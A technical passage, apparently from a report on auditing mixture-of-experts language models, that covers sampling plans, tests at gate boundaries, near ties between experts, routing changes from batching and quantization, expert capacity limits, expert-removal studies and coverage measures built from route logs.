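Proportional sampling is enough if the auditor wants only to estimate the overall failure rate or put an upper limit on it, provided that traffic will stay much the same, failures in different regions do similar harm, and nothing suggests that a particular expert is bad. It then does at least as well as random testing, and the auditor does not have to guess where the failures are.

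If one of these conditions fails, the affected experts need a minimum number of tests. Every expert needs a minimum if the auditor intends to make a claim about each one. The size of the minimum depends on the highest failure rate $t$ that the auditor could accept for that expert:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

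An auditor can work out $t$ from a plausible change in traffic. Suppose the model must fail on no more than 0.5 percent of inputs even if E's share rises to 10 percent. If the other experts fail on 0.1 percent of their inputs, they contribute 0.09 percentage points. E can contribute the remaining 0.41 points, which allows it a failure rate of 4.1 percent. Ruling out a higher rate takes 72 failure-free tests, but proportional sampling would provide only 10.

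A minimum of this size takes few tests from the large experts. If E gets 72 of the 1,000 tests and the others share the remaining 928 in proportion to their traffic, A gets 469 tests instead of 500. If only A is bad, failing on 0.4 percent of its inputs, the chance of finding a failure drops from 0.865 to 0.847. If only E is bad, failing on 20 percent of its inputs, the chance rises from 0.893 to almost 1.

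If the budget isn't fixed, the auditor can start with the proportional allocation and add tests until every expert has at least 299. This takes 149 more tests for C, 259 for D and 289 for E, for a total of 1,697. The larger plan is at least as likely to find a failure as 1,000 random tests, since adding tests cannot lower that chance. If every test passes, the results also support the conclusion that each expert's failure rate is below 1 percent. If the auditor cannot run 299 tests on some expert, they should publish the weaker limit that its tests support, such as 26 percent for E after 10 tests without a failure.

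These minimums are practical for five experts, but not for a language model with thousands of experts that run in combination, as a later section explains.

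## Testing inputs near the gate's boundaries

As the electricity example showed, testing each expert on typical inputs can miss a misplaced gate boundary. Suppose a model with hard routing has two experts and takes a single input $x$, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The lower expert is correct only when $x$ is below 0, and the upper expert is correct only when $x$ is 0 or above. The gate should switch experts at 0, but training has put the boundary at 0.02. The model therefore sends inputs between 0 and 0.02 to the lower expert and gets them wrong, which is 1 percent of all inputs.

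An auditor who tests only clear cases, such as inputs more than 0.1 from the boundary, will never see a failure. If the auditor instead runs 1,000 random tests, about 10 will land in the misrouted strip, so the auditor will almost certainly find the error. But if the boundary were at 0.0002, only one input in 10,000 would fail, and 1,000 random tests would miss the error about 90 percent of the time.

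### Tests on and beside the boundary

Ordinary programs have the same problem when a programmer writes "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". In 1980 White and Cohen proposed domain testing to find such errors. It tests inputs on and just beside each boundary between regions that a program treats differently. Kaner explains in *Teaching Domain Testing* that programs tend to fail more at boundaries because some errors occur only there. For a field that accepts whole numbers from 0 to 99, the usual tests are −1, 0, 99 and 100. Beginners often add 1, 2, 97 and 98, which are unnecessary.

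An auditor who can read the gate knows where its boundary is, but has to test the experts to learn where it should be. In the example, the auditor can run both experts at 0.0199 and 0.0201. The upper expert is right on both inputs and the lower expert is wrong on both, so the boundary is too far to the right. The same method works for a boundary at 0.0002, as long as the tests are close enough to it. To find where the lower expert starts to fail, the auditor can test it halfway between −1, where it is right, and 0.0199, where it is wrong, and keep halving the interval that contains the change. Ten tests narrow the location to an interval about 0.001 wide.

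When each input consists of many numbers, the boundary is a surface, and a pair of tests checks only one spot on it. Even a flat surface in $d$ dimensions takes $d$ points to pin down, and the gates in language models receive thousands of numbers. Boundary tests will also miss a pocket of misrouted inputs deep inside a region, where the gate strongly favors the wrong expert, so they supplement the random tests within each region. Even a small amount of misrouting is worth this effort because, as in the insurance claims example, a minority of misrouted inputs can cause most of a model's error.

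### How far the output jumps

Under Top-K routing, the output can change suddenly at a boundary. Suppose expert $a$ is about to leave the chosen set and expert $b$ is about to replace it. At the tie they have the same score, so they also have the same weight $g$. The other chosen experts keep their weights, because swapping two equal scores leaves the total unchanged. The output therefore jumps by

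$$\text{jump} = g\,\lvert E_a(x) - E_b(x)\rvert$$

If the two experts output 4 and 1, the jump is 0.3 if the expert's weight is 0.1, and 3 if it is 1, as under hard routing. The expert at the cutoff has the lowest score of those chosen, so its renormalised weight is at most $1/K$. Top-8 routing therefore limits the jump to an eighth of the difference between the two experts' outputs.

Soft routing has no such jump, because both experts contribute on both sides of the boundary and their weights change continuously, though the change can still be steep. In one experiment in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026), a trained gate gave a single expert at least 70 percent of the weight on at least 97 percent of test inputs. A soft model with that gate would switch between experts over a narrow range of inputs.

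An auditor can measure a jump in the output without knowing the right answer. If the right answer changes smoothly, a jump of 3 means the output is wrong by at least 1.5 on one side of the boundary. Finding no jump is weaker evidence, since two experts can give the same wrong answer. In some tasks the right answer does jump, for example when a fee changes at an age limit, and the auditor then needs to check that the model's output jumps in the same place.

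Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, moved an input across a gate boundary in one layer of a small image model with 32 experts and Top-4 routing. As they made the step smaller, the change in output did not shrink to zero, which means the output jumps at the boundary. They deliberately chose an input with a large jump, so the experiment shows that such jumps exist but not how common they are.

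They also tested smoothing the cutoff by gradually bringing in experts whose scores are just below it. In a language model with Top-2 routing, smoothing used about half an extra expert per token on average. It lowered perplexity from 35.5 to 34.4 on ordinary text and from 44.2 to 42.9 on text altered to mislead the model. The alterations raised perplexity by 8.7 without smoothing and by 8.5 with it, so the smoothed model was better overall but hardly more robust. A version that used smoothing in training and ordinary Top-2 routing afterwards kept about three quarters of the improvement. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better training, with less from removing the jumps at the cutoff when the model is in use.

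### Finding and testing near ties

For text or images, an auditor cannot slide the input along a line until it reaches a boundary, but the gate's scores show how close each input is. The useful quantity is the gap between the $K$th highest score and the next one:

$$\gamma(x) = s_{(K)}(x) - s_{(K+1)}(x)$$

A small gap $\gamma$ between the two scores marks a near tie. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) proves that the chosen experts cannot change if every score moves by less than $\gamma/2$. With scores of 1.30 and 1.20, for example, the choice stays the same as long as every score moves by less than 0.05. The guarantee does not account for limits on how many tokens an expert can accept.

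Most near ties involve only two experts. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that, for gates with linear scores, the space near three-way ties becomes negligible compared with the space near two-way ties as the margin that defines "near" shrinks relative to the range of inputs. They also model an input that drifts at random and find that it will reach a two-way tie first. If the distance to the nearest boundary equals one standard deviation of the accumulated drift, the input has at least a 32 percent chance of having crossed a boundary. At two standard deviations, the minimum falls to about 5 percent. Someone trying to cross a boundary could do so more easily, but they leave that case to future work.

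The auditor can use these gaps in four steps:

1. Record the gap, the chosen experts and the first expert left out for a large sample of traffic. The outputs cannot replace this record, because two routes can produce identical token probabilities, as *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out.
2. Test extra inputs with small gaps.
3. Run pairs of inputs that mean the same thing but take different routes.
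4. Run the first expert left out, here called the displaced expert, on the same input and compare the results.

For the second step, the auditor can treat the near ties as a group with its own traffic share and minimum number of tests. If 5 percent of traffic has a gap below the chosen threshold, 1,000 proportional tests will include about 50 near ties, but ruling out a 1 percent failure rate among them takes 299 tests of near ties. The auditor can easily adjust the size of the group by changing the threshold. According to *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), the share of inputs near a regular boundary is roughly proportional to the width of the band around it, so halving a narrow threshold roughly halves the group.

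The third step, like the earlier check on sines, works even when nobody knows the right answer. A question about a dose of 0.5 grams should get the same answer as one about 500 milligrams. If the answers differ in substance, at least one is wrong. Wording can also affect a model that has no gate, so the auditor needs a comparison group of pairs of questions that mean the same thing and take the same route. Suppose the answers differ in 6 percent of the pairs with different routes and 2 percent of the pairs with the same route. The gate is then a likely cause, though the two groups may also differ in how much the wording changed. These tests also take more runs than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues count each group of related inputs as a single test, so if each group needs five runs, 30 runs are enough for only six tests.

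The fourth step avoids the problem of wording, because only the expert changes. There are four possible results for each input:

| Chosen expert | Displaced expert | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The choice of expert does not matter here |
| Passes | Fails | The gate chose well, but a small change in scores would cause a failure |
| Fails | Passes | The boundary may be in the wrong place |
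| Fails | Fails | Moving this boundary would not help |

A single result in the third row may be luck. If the displaced expert also does better on new inputs from the same side of the boundary, the developer should move the boundary. When $K$ is 2 or more, the auditor swaps only the expert at the cutoff and keeps the others, so the comparison shows how well each of the two swapped experts works in combination with the others.

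### Which boundaries to test first

Five experts form 10 pairs, and each pair may share a boundary. At 299 tests per boundary, an auditor would need up to 2,990 tests, which may be practical. A layer with 128 experts has 8,128 pairs, which would take up to about 2.4 million tests. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers, or about 390,000 pairs in all. These figures are upper limits, because some pairs may never tie for the last place. The electricity predictor has three experts but only two boundaries, since its cold-weather and hot-weather regions never meet.

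The log of gaps shows which pairs of experts compete. The auditor can give each pair a rough priority by multiplying the number of inputs near the boundary, the change in output when the two experts are swapped, and the harm a wrong output would do. The boundary between A and B may need few tests if the two experts agree along it, even if many inputs fall nearby. If E handles drug doses, the boundary between A and E may need many tests despite having few inputs near it.

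Measuring the change in output takes only computing time, so the auditor can do it on many inputs before anyone judges an answer. The auditor would also be wise to test some randomly chosen boundaries further down the list, because a boundary where both experts give the same wrong answer will rank low.

### When the route changes but the input does not

A near tie between experts can also cause the same input to take different routes on different runs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double precision, $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ gives 1. The differences inside a model are normally tiny, but they can change which expert is chosen when the scores are nearly tied.

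The order of additions can depend on how the company runs the model. Serving software processes several users' requests together in a batch, and often picks a faster way of adding for each batch size. *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that the batch size and the number and type of processors can change the output even when the model always picks the most likely token, and that this makes auditing harder.

Near ties are normal in large language models. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured the gaps in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which both run eight experts per token in each layer. The median gap was between 0.047 and 0.078, depending on the model and the text, which means the last expert chosen had only about 5 to 8 percent more weight than the first one left out. Between 62 and 79 percent of gate decisions had a gap below 0.1. A threshold of 0.1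 would therefore select most decisions in these models, so an auditor would need a much smaller threshold or would have to rank near ties by how much the output changes. Some layers may also need more attention than others. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that small, meaningless noise changed which experts the gate chose, and that the effect depended strongly on the layer.

Two studies ran the same model in two programs, one for training and one for serving, and compared the routes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, used Qwen3-30B-A3B and its answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10 percent of the gate decisions differed, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. If the differences had been independent across the 48 layers, over 99 percent of tokens would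 have been affected, so some tokens are more prone to routing differences than others.

In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found even more frequent changes in a smaller model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat. At 6,000 sampled positions in its answers, the two programs chose different experts in an average of 3.69 of the 24 layers, and they chose the same experts in every layer at only 8 percent of positions. An auditor who tests a model in one program while the company serves it in another may therefore be testing different routes from the ones users get for most tokens.

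### Whether the outputs change too

Different routes can lead to the same answer. Yu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two programs gave to likely next tokens and counted how often the two values differed by a factor of more than about 1.65. In a similar model without experts, this happened for 0.003 percent of the probabilities. In the routed model, it happened for 10.35 percent where at least one layer's experts differed, and for 4.51 percent where the experts matched in every layer. Route changes at the current token therefore explain only part of the difference. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes at earlier tokens may explain some of the rest, but they could not test this because the full history of routes matched for only 0.25 percent of tokens.

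Ma and colleagues changed the routes directly by recording which experts ran in the serving program and making the training program use the same ones. The divergence between the two programs' token probabilities fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they had measured for a model without experts. Tokens with very large differences in probability became about ten times rarer. In the mixture-of-experts model they tested, route changes seem to cause most of the extra divergence that comes with having experts.

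Quantization causes larger changes. Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, stored each parameter of three models in 4 bits. On average, this replaced 0.53 of the eight experts chosen in each gate decision in OLMoE, 0.47 of six in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and 0.80 of eight in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In OLMoE, nearly all the changes swapped the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts. To measure the harm from these changes, they ran the original OLMoE with the quantized model's expert choices but its own full-precision parameters. The changed choices alone caused only 2.7 percent of the increase in prediction loss from quantization.

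Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *EAC-MoE*, got a very different result from a similar experiment. With 3-bit parameters, changed routing alone raised the perplexity of Mixtral-8x7B from 3.84 to 4.17, compared with 4.65 for the fully compressed model. Converting perplexity to prediction loss makes the two studies comparable:

| Model | Bits | Experts chosen | Share of added loss from changed routing alone |
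|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 4 | 8 of 64 | 2.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3 | 2 of 8 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-moe-16b | 3 | 6 of 64 | 39% |

Rougher compression may explain part of the difference, since it can change the scores enough to replace more important experts. In Mixtral, the replaced expert can also carry up to half the weight, compared with up to an eighth under Top-8 routing with renormalisation. The experiments also differed in that the 3-bit study copied the compressed model's gate scores as well as its choice of experts, so its figures include changes in weight. An auditor can't assume that route changes are harmless in another model just because they were harmless in OLMoE.

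Keeping the original routes also doesn't guarantee better outputs. When Sakthivel and colleagues left OLMoE's gates uncompressed, route changes fell by 20 percent but the loss got slightly worse.

The average loss may also hide changes in individual outputs. Felicio counted how often compression changed the most likely next token, then repeated the count with the original routing restored. Routing accounted for 7 to 15 percent of the changed tokens at 4 bits and 48 to 66 percent at 8 bits. Compression to 8 bits changes fewer tokens, but near ties in the gate cause a larger share of those changes. Felicio adds that rounding the gate's scores can create exact ties, which may account for part of the 8-bit figure.

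Final answers can change even when accuracy does not. *Exact on Paper* (2026) tested the same requests in different orders, which changed only the batches. Some answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Storing the model's cache of earlier tokens at lower precision doubled the rate of such changes while accuracy stayed about the same. The experiments did not isolate the gate's effect, and models without experts can also be sensitive to batching. But the result matters for an audit of rare failures, because a dangerous output may appear in only some batches. If an input fails in 10 percent of batches, an auditor would need to run it in 29 separate batches to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure.

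### Experts that run out of room

Some systems limit how many tokens an expert may process at once. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) sets the limit at $C = \gamma_c \bar{N}$, where $\bar{N}$ is the average number of tokens per expert and $\gamma_c$ is a factor that the operator chooses. If a batch has 256 tokens and each selects 8 of 64 experts, the average is 32 tokens per expert. With a factor of 1.5, each expert can process up to 48. If 60 tokens select the same expert, it will not process 12 of them. The system can drop the latest arrivals or choose tokens to drop at random, and one variant adds experts on the same processor to each token's options.

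Even when the gap is large, a token may lose its first-choice expert because other tokens have already filled it. If the limit applies to a whole batch, those tokens may come from another user's request. An auditor who sends one short request at a time to an idle server may never reach the limit.

Unusual inputs can cause more tokens to be dropped. *OpenMoE* (2024), a report on an early open model, describes how an expert that tends to receive line breaks can reach its capacity when a text contains many of them, so that it drops later tokens. The model dropped few tokens on text like its general training data, but many of the later ones on instruction-following data, which was less familiar to the gate. If a system limits how many tokens each expert can process, the auditor should test long inputs, repetitive inputs and full batches, and log every token that an expert drops.

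### Testing the model as deployed

An audit must therefore use the configuration users will get: the same compressed parameters, serving software, processors, cache precision and capacity limits, with batches that resemble real traffic. Matching the original parameters is not enough, even for safety tests. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, describes a study in which Pape and colleagues changed only the serving software, keeping the same parameters, prompts and hardware. The success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, changed by 8.9 percentage points. Pape and colleagues did not attribute the change to routing, but whatever the cause, an auditor whose software differs from the company's could report the wrong rate.

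Some serving software has a mode that makes results independent of batch size by always adding numbers in the same order. This removes one source of route changes. However, *IsoMoE* cites a case in which such a mode cut the number of tokens processed per second by up to 52 percent, so a company may not use it for ordinary traffic. An auditor can still use it to reproduce a failure and find its cause, but should measure the failure rate in the mode that the company uses.

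Verma distinguishes three things that an operator might need to keep stable: the exact text, the result of each task, and the average score. For a safety audit, the exact text usually matters less than whether each output is acceptable. The auditor can run the near ties and the most harmful test cases several times in different batches, and count an input as a failure if any run gives an unacceptable output. This identifies inputs that can fail. To estimate how often users see a failure, the auditor should use the proportion of runs that failed. If the company later changes the compression, the serving software or the capacity limits, the auditor needs to log the gate regions again and repeat these tests.

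## What can be tested in a sparse language model

In the model with experts A to E, an auditor can test expert E by giving it an input and judging its answer. An expert in a sparse language model, however, produces only an intermediate result for one token in one layer, not an answer. The auditor therefore has to give the whole model a prompt, record which experts ran, and judge the finished text.

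Each answer also involves a large part of the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts per token in each of its 48 layers, so a 500-token answer involves 192,000 expert runs, an average of about 31 for each of the model's 6,144 experts. Even an expert that runs on only one token in 500 runs in about 63 percent of answers of that length. Different experts therefore run in many of the same answers, so the auditor can't add up failure rates expert by expert as with A to E.

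The minimum of 299 tests per expert also becomes much less informative. An auditor could soon collect 299 acceptable answers involving a given expert, but if that expert takes part in most answers, the tests provide little more than an upper limit on the failure rate of the whole model.

### Counting experts and routes

The following counts exclude shared experts and use the numbers of layers and experts reported in *When Are Experts Misrouted* (2026) and *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026).

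| Model | Layers with experts | Experts run per layer | Experts in total | Possible sets in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 2 of 8 | 256 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 4 of 32 | 768 | 35,960 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 6 of 64 | 1,664 | 75 million |
| OLMoE | 16 | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 1.4 trillion |

Tests can reach every expert that the gate uses. Suppose the rarest experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B each run on one token in 10,000. A varied sample of 100,000 tokens would have about a 0.005 percent chance of missing any given one. Even if all 6,144 experts were that rare, the sample would miss fewer than one on average. Experts that never run seem to be uncommon. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports only three in a small research model with 8,192 experts.

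Tests cannot cover every route. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, each with 1.4 trillion possible sets of experts, so a single token could take about $10^{583}$ routes. Even a large training run, with around $10^{13}$ tokens, covers almost none of them.

### Removing experts

Researchers often study what an expert does by removing it. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for experts whose outputs contain extremely large numbers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest values from three experts in early layers were 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert produced a value above 63.5. They called these three "super experts" and skipped them whenever the gate chose them, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For comparison, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts, either from anywhere in the model or from the same layers.

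The table shows average test scores. The first three rows cover nine general tests, and the last two cover five harder tests of science, mathematics and programming.

| Model | Experts removed | Original | Super experts removed | Random removal, any layer | Random removal, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 | 60.2 |
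| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

The DeepSeek totals include shared experts and are probably slightly too high. The figure of 1,782 is 27 layers times 66 experts, but the first layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite has no separate experts.

Su and colleagues traced the damage to how the model handles the first token of a text. The gate gives the super experts very high scores for that token, whatever the text is about. The experts' large outputs stay with the token through later layers, and the attention mechanism, which controls how much each token draws on the others, then puts much of its weight on that token. After the researchers removed the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, attention to the first token fell by roughly 90 percent in most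 layers. On 500 mathematics problems, nearly every answer became repetitive and ran to the length limit.

The same experts stood out on web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics problems and code, and they also stood out before the models' post-training. Nearly any test will therefore exercise them. An auditor should still check them after compression, since damage to one could affect every answer. Perplexity alone may understate this damage. Removing DeepSeek-R1's super experts raised its perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18 but reduced its scores on both sets of competition mathematics problems to zero.

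Removing an expert shows how much the model depends on it for a particular set of tests, but not what knowledge the expert stores. Mathematics scores collapsed without the super experts because the model could no longer write a coherent solution, so the result does not mean that three experts contain the model's mathematical knowledge.

A removal that changes nothing is weak evidence that an expert is safe. If an expert causes a dangerous answer once in 100,000 prompts, removing it will hardly affect a benchmark score. The random removals also covered at most 15 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, since there were five runs with three experts each. If one percent of the other experts were just as important, 15 random picks would miss all of them 86 percent of the time.

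The result can also depend on which tokens the researcher scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b. The model's prediction loss on prompts rose by less than 10 percent, but its loss on answers rose substantially. An auditor who scored only the prompts would have concluded that the other 20 experts in each layer hardly mattered.

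An auditor can learn more by starting from a known failure. If removing one expert stops a harmful answer, and removing similar experts does not, the failure depends on that expert. The fault may still lie in an earlier layer that passed the expert a bad input.

### Whether experts have subjects

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the work in mixture-of-experts models goes to the same few experts whatever the subject. If they are right, an auditor can't count on finding a medical expert to test with medical questions. They ran three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine fields. For each field, they listed the experts that the gate favoured most in each layer. When they compared two fields, on average about 87 percent of the experts on either list were on both. In one middle layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B,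 five of the 128 experts received 67 percent of the gate's total weight. In a small case study, the members of such a group, which they call a "standing committee", responded to question words and common grammatical words, while technical terms went to varying experts outside it.

These figures probably overstate how much subjects share experts in ordinary use. Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the gate's weights only at the last token of each prompt, and multiple-choice prompts tend to end similarly. Xu, Cui and colleagues counted expert use across whole prompts in DeepSeek-R1 and found it much less concentrated. Routing can also change once a model starts to answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b routed unrelated texts almost identically while the model processed them as input. As the model generated its answer to a hard exam question, its use of experts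 moved away from that pattern.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found much narrower roles. They gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert had an especially large effect and asked it to describe what the expert did. One expert in OLMoE completed chemical suffixes such as "-amine", another closed brackets in mathematical typesetting code, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to the administrative geography of Iran. Given only a description, a second language model could usually identify which new passages had activated the expert.

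They then tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 new sentences each, written to match the expert's description. In most cases, the expert ran and was among the top eight contributors in its layer to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive in 80 percent of cases. OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts, so an average expert is inactive on 87.5 percent of tokens, and the 80 percent figure is weak evidence by itself. The evidence for the descriptions is that the experts ran much more often on the matching sentences. But because the descriptions came from passages where each expert had its largest effects, they may leave out much of what the expert usually does.

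In contrast to these narrow roles, Lasy and colleagues counted about 11 topics per expert. They suggest that training may be part of the reason, because developers often balance the experts' workloads within a small batch of text. If the batch covers only a few subjects, the gate has to spread each subject over many experts.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, tested the effect of batch size directly. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, so they knew that a clean division would give each language four of the 32 experts. When they balanced the experts' workloads within each text, the experts became less specialised by language. Balancing over as many as 64 texts let them specialise while still sharing the work fairly evenly. The finding also held in a model 35 times larger. Specialisation therefore depends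 partly on a training choice, so an auditor can't assume that one model's experts are as specialised as another's.

Even here, models that always sent each token to its own language's experts did worse than models with learned gates. The best models fixed the experts for about half the tokens, those most typical of one language, and let the gate choose for the rest.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They examined individual neurons, the small units that make up each expert. In six models, they picked the 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer that contributed most to each kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent. Random sets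 of the same size would share about 6 percent.

Neurons for different subjects often sat in the same expert, but each subject's neurons were spread unevenly across the experts. For a typical subject, 13 to 23 percent of the experts held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons that mattered only for that subject, and the gate used those experts more for that subject than for others. An expert can therefore be used more for one subject and still contain neurons for several.

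A test's format matters as well as its subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions and open-ended text of the same kind shared about 35 percent of their most important neurons, while samples in the same format shared 61 to 67 percent. An auditor who tests medical safety only with multiple-choice questions may therefore miss many of the neurons the model uses to give medical advice in conversation.

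Different solutions to the same problem can activate different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions, written by 60 models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same question written by different models shared about 60 percent of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different questions written by the same model. An auditor should therefore vary the wording, format and style of the tests, and check the route logs to see which additional experts this activates.

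### Why similar experts still need testing

Testing only one of several similar experts may miss failures in the others. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, compared the experts' outputs on sample text in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. By three measures of variety, the experts in a layer had no more variety than a set of completely distinct experts 63 to 65 percent as large. But the measures are based on each expert's average output and how much that output varies, so two experts could match on both and still differ on a rare input that causes harm.

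Tian and colleagues also found substantial overlap, this time in the inputs that experts receive. But in all 18 combinations of model and layer that they examined, the experts the gate chose fitted the token better than alternative experts with similar workloads. The alternatives typically left about 28 percent more of the token's representation unexplained. In a separate experiment on three models, adding the lower-ranked chosen experts improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. Similarity between experts can help a developer decide which ones to compress, but it does not justify skipping an expert in an audit.

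### Measuring coverage from route logs

A route log records which experts ran for each token in each layer. An auditor can use it to report how much of the model the tests covered.

The simplest measure of coverage is the number of experts used during testing. The auditor should also report how many separate prompts had tokens routed to each expert, since 300 tokens in one answer are not 300 independent tests. The auditor should look first at the least-tested experts in each layer.

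A count of touched experts does not show whether a few of them did nearly all the work. The effective number of experts does. If $p_i$ is expert $i$'s share of all expert runs in a layer, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The effective number of experts is the exponential of the entropy of their traffic shares. It equals the number of experts if all shares are equal, and falls towards 1 as traffic concentrates on one expert. For experts A to E, with traffic shares of 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1 percent, the effective number is about 3.2. If a layer has an effective number of 90 in ordinary use but only 40 in the tests, the tests are concentrated on too few experts. Even if the two numbers are equal, the busiest experts in the tests could differ from those in ordinary use, so the auditor should also compare the individual shares.

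Neither measure accounts for routes that the tests have not reached. An estimate from ecology can help. Ecologists use it to find the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not yet seen, and Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to software testing. If $n$ tests include $f_1$ routes that occurred exactly once, the share of traffic on routes not yet seen is about

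$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 tests and finds 400 routes that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next test takes a new route is 400 out of 10,000, or 4 percent. To see why, imagine that any one of the 10,000 tests had been the last. Its route would have been new only if no other test had taken it, which is true of 400 tests.

The estimate requires tests drawn at random from the traffic of interest, so prompts aimed at suspect experts do not count towards it. Böhme tried the method on six programs, using automated tests that ran for a combined 8.2 months. The method was reasonably accurate even though the testing tool chose new inputs partly based on earlier results, which breaks the assumption of random sampling.

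A figure of 4 percent does not measure how often the model fails, because the model may handle every unseen route well and may still fail on a route that has already passed one test.

The result also depends on what counts as a route. If the auditor records every expert for every token, almost every answer will have a unique route and the estimate will be close to 100 percent. Even a much simpler record can have this problem. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, recorded only the top-scoring expert in each of 24 layers with 16 experts per layer. In a standard model, 7.18 million tokens took 6.26 million different paths. If $s$ million of those paths occurred once, the others occurred at least twice, so

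$$s + 2(6.26 - s) \le 7.18$$

At least 5.3 million paths therefore occurred only once, and the estimated share of tokens on unseen paths is at least 74 percent. This estimate is rough because neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent.

Gu and colleagues calculated an effective number of 4.82 million paths from the same data. The effective number cannot exceed the number of tokens, which was 7.18 million, so a larger sample might well give a higher figure. The effective number is more reliable for the experts in one layer, because the sample has far more tokens than the layer has experts.

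An auditor can get a useful estimate by grouping routes more coarsely, for example by the most-used expert in each of three chosen layers. Each answer then has one route, and many answers share a route. The auditor should choose the grouping before testing and publish it with the result, because merging groups can lower the estimate but never raise it.

Coarse grouping loses detail, but many detailed paths may function similarly. Gu and colleagues took a version of the model whose neighbouring layers shared a gate and restricted routing to the 500 paths most common early in training. After further training, the average test score was 48.9, compared with 48.7 without the restriction. But experts are not freely interchangeable. When the researchers randomly reassigned the experts in every layer of the standard model, its perplexity rose by 5,328 percent. An unseen path is therefore a good reason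 to run an extra test, but does not by itself indicate failure.

The same reasoning works for experts, although each answer uses many of them. The auditor can estimate how many new experts the next answer will use by dividing the number of experts that appeared in exactly one answer by the total number of answers. If 12 experts each appeared in only one of 1,000 answers, the auditor can expect about one new expert per 83 further answers.

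### Why touching an expert is weak evidence

Suppose the tests used all 6,144 experts and every answer was acceptable. An expert used in only one answer has passed only one test. By the earlier formula, that one test rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only a failure rate above 95 percent among answers that use the expert.

One test also covers little of what an expert does. If the 11 topics that Lasy and colleagues found for a typical expert came up equally often, reaching all of them would take 33 random tests on average. It would take more if some topics were rare. The neuron results support the same conclusion, because a mathematics prompt and a medical prompt can run the same expert but depend on mostly different parts of it.

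An expert may also run without having much effect. Herbst and colleagues point out that the gate can choose an expert whose output is close to zero, so they measured an expert's effect by multiplying its gate weight by the size of its output. An auditor who can read each expert's output could count an expert as touched only when this product exceeds a set threshold.

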